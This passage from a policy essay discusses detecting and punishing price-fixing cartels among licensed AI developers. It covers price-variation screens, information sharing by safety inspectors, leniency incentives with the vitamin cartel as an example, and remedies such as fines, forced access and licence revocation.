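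There are good theoretical reasons to expect a cartel's prices to be steady. Members find it troublesome to renegotiate whenever costs change, and they may hold back price changes to avoid making customers suspicious. But the evidence came from one product and one conspiracy. When Abrantes-Metz and colleagues applied the test to petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002, they found no suspicious groups of stations. Either the stations were competing or the test had missed a cartel, and the data could not show which. They also noted that a Justice Department unit spent six years in the 1970s looking for identical bids without uncovering a single conspiracy.

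### Removing the fall in costs

Suppose two groups of AI providers charge the following prices for the same set of tasks over four quarters, while the cost of computing falls from 80 to 32. A third group passes on only half of that fall.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 80 | 60 | 48 | 32 | |
| Group A's price | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 1.1% |
| Group B's price | 100 | 80 | 68 | 52 | 23% |
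| Group C's price | 100 | 90 | 84 | 76 | 10% |

Group A's prices average 98.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.12, or 1.1% of the average. Group B's prices average 75 with a standard deviation of about 17.5, or 23% of the average. An investigator who knew only the perch study would suspect A and clear B and C, since even C's 10% is slightly above the figure for perch after the conspiracy ended.

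With the cost of computing subtracted, B's margin is 20 in every quarter, so its price changed only because computing got cheaper. C's margin rises from 20 to 44, which needs an explanation, and A's rises from 20 to 65. B could still be in a cartel, because the members could agree to add 20 to whatever computing costs. The investigator would have to ask whether 20 is more than competing providers would need to cover research and their other expenses.

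A's prices prove nothing by themselves. If its cost had gone 80, 78, 79, 77, perhaps because of a long contract for chips, its margin would also have been 20 throughout. A provider might also keep its price steady while improving its model, which gives customers more for the same money, so the prices have to be for a fixed set of tasks, as with the price cap described earlier.

Cartels can adapt to screens too. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues thought their test would still work if cartels knew about it, because changing and coordinating prices is costly. That is less true of AI licensees, whose software could add harmless-looking price changes every day at almost no cost. A rising margin would be harder to hide, and the OECD paper notes that a cartel could escape detection completely only by not raising prices.

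Screens are therefore mainly useful for deciding where to investigate. South Korea's system for screening public contracts at first flagged so many cases that officials had trouble choosing among them. After improvements, it contributed to 13 cases between 2018 and 2021, compared with three in the previous eleven years.

### What safety inspectors may pass on

A competition authority usually needs some suspicion before it can demand a company's documents. Safety inspectors can inspect a company without any suspicion, and may come across evidence of a cartel while checking something else.

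The European Commission's *Article 74*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires the national authorities that supervise AI products to tell the Commission and national competition authorities each year about anything that may interest them, subject to confidentiality rules. But the Commission's own AI Office supervises general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, so the duty is poorly suited to frontier developers. Yearly reporting is also slow, and the American nuclear rule, which requires prompt reports, is a better model.

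Developers may tell inspectors less if anything they say can reach a competition authority. The law could limit this problem by requiring inspectors to pass on only evidence of agreements on prices, customers, territories or sales volumes. A message in which one licensee promises another not to sell to German banks should reach the competition authority within days, while an incident report that mentions what a safety filter costs should stay with the safety regulator. The competition authority should use an inspector's report as grounds to open an inquiry and then collect its own evidence, so that it can't use safety inspections to get around the limits on its powers.

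That protection for incident reports should not cover a commercial agreement hidden inside one. Otherwise licensees could use the reports to exchange price lists under its cover.

### The first member to confess

Most evidence of secret cartels comes from their members. Under a leniency programme, the first company to report a cartel and help investigators avoids prosecution or a fine. Companies that come forward later get a reduced penalty at best, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

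Leniency helped to break the vitamin cartel, which ran from January 1990 to February 1999. Its members fixed the prices of vitamins A, B2, B5, C, E and beta carotene, allocated sales, and met to check that everyone had complied. On May 20, 1999, the Swiss company Roche agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500 million and the German company BASF agreed to pay $225 million (Department of Justice, *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines*, 1999). The Department of Justice protected the French company Rhône-Poulenc, also a member of the cartel, from prosecution because it had supplied information that the department said it needed to solve the case.

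Two Roche executives also accepted prison terms and fines. Kuno Sommer agreed to four months and $100,000, partly for lying to investigators in 1997. His former colleague Roland Brönnimann agreed to five months and $150,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The European Commission did not fine the companies until November 2001. Roche's share was $405.9 million, as converted in Pink Sheet's *Vitamin price fixing* (2001).

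Sommer's lie shows that investigators were asking about vitamins well before the case broke, and companies have more reason to confess when they expect to be caught. The OECD paper reports that leniency applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020. They recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD 2025). Fear of customers' lawsuits may explain part of the fall, but PYMNTS notes that applications also declined in the United States, where such lawsuits have long been common. Authorities also opened fewer investigations on their own initiative while applications were falling, which may have made it look safer not to confess.

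### Could a licensee afford to confess?

A licensee that joins a cartel could be fined, and the regulator might also decide that it is unfit to hold a licence. A confession would give the regulator proof that the company took part.

Suppose a cartel member holds a licence worth $20 billion and expects another $3 billion in cartel profits. It sees a 20% chance of being caught, in which case it would lose those profits and pay a $1 billion fine. If it confesses first, it gives up the profits but pays no fine.

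| Rule on licences | Expected cost of silence | Cost of confessing first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses a licence | 20% of $4 billion = $0.8 billion | $3 billion |
| Every member loses its licence | 20% of $24 billion = $4.8 billion | $23 billion |
| Every member except the first to confess loses its licence | 20% of $24 billion = $4.8 billion | $3 billion |

The member confesses only under the last rule. If the threat to its licence applied to everyone, the member would stay silent, but exempting the first confessor makes that threat the main reason to confess. A smaller licence penalty would also work, as long as it cost the member more than $11 billion, or $3.5 billion if better screening raised the chance of discovery to 40%.

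The licence terms should therefore guarantee that the first cartel member to confess keeps its licence, and that the confession will not count against the company at renewal. One application should secure its place as first to confess in every participating state, since a company will hesitate to confess to American regulators if European ones might still fine it. The guarantee should cover only the cartel, so if the members had also agreed to conceal a dangerous flaw, the regulator would still have to make the company fix it.

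Customers could still sue. American law already lets a successful leniency applicant pay only single damages on its own sales if it helps the plaintiffs, and the treaty could require other states to do the same.

A government that had encouraged the cartel would be harder to deal with. If a company confessed, the government could cancel its military contracts, delay its permits for new data centres or prosecute it for revealing secrets. The treaty could forbid such retaliation and let the company complain to a panel from other states, but no panel could prove why a defence ministry chose a different supplier. State-owned developers will probably never confess without their government's approval. The regime would do better to offer their employees a reward and protection from dismissal, though an employee living in that country would still take a considerable risk.

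### Remedies, from fines to loss of the licence

Fines disrupt the service least, but they have to be very large. The Los Angeles Times' *Cartel to Pay $725 Million in Vitamin Price Fixing* reported that Roche had earned $3.3 billion on vitamins since the conspiracy began. Its American fine was about 15% of that. If members see a one-in-five chance of being caught, a fine must be five times their gain to deter them. Five licensees that each gained $1 billion would therefore have to pay a total of $25 billion. Antitrust fines in the jurisdictions that JD Supra's *Global Antitrust Enforcement Report* (2026) surveyed totalled $7.7 billion in 2025. A fine large enough to deter could lead a financially weak licensee to cut its safety work, so the regulator should let it pay in instalments and forbid it to reduce its safety budget until the fine is paid.

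Damages add to the deterrent and compensate the customers. A licensee should have to pay them in cash, because credits for future tokens would tie customers to the company that overcharged them. Damages pose the same risk to safety spending as fines, and neither remedy brings in a new competitor.

Forced access can do more when licensees have divided the market. The regulator could require each of them to serve customers in every participating state, or to supply independent companies that resell its models. The order could also include compulsory licences for patents and shared software, but it should not cover the weights of a dangerous model, because each extra copy increases the risk of theft. Resellers would need to check their customers as carefully as the licensee does, and someone would have to supervise the order for years.

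If the regime caps the number of licences, the regulator could admit another developer, but one may not be enough. In the simple model of collusion, six licensees need a discount factor of at least 0.83 to sustain collusion, compared with 0.80 for five, so patient companies could bring the newcomer into the cartel and keep colluding unless they expected more to follow. Admitting another developer is a poor choice when it would seriously increase the pressure to race, or when no applicant meets the safety standard. In those cases, the regulator could license the newcomer to sell existing models but not to train frontier models.

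Separation can mean selling a shareholding, selling a business or splitting a company in two. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and a court could order licensees to sell their stakes in one another if those links had helped them collude. Separating a cloud business from a model developer is harder, and splitting a developer in two is harder still. Both halves would want the same weights and the same safety engineers, and the split would add another frontier developer to the race. Separation can also be slow. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company did not break up until 1984.

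The most severe remedy is to revoke the licence, which has precedents. The nuclear regulator may suspend or revoke a licence after a court finds that its holder broke antitrust law in the licensed activity. For radio, the court itself may revoke the licence, under a provision reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). But revoking one of five AI licences would leave four sellers, who would find it easier to collude. Revoking all five would cut off every hospital that used their models. Engineers who lost their jobs might also take what they knew to a developer outside the regime.

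Licensees would understand this, and they would not confess because of a threat they didn't believe. A more credible penalty would be to bar a guilty licensee from signing new customers for a year, while it kept serving existing ones and maintained its safeguards. In the example above, this ban would be enough if it cost the member more than $11 billion. The regulator should revoke a licence only after repeated offences, and only when a qualified developer is ready to take over the customers, computing power and safety staff.
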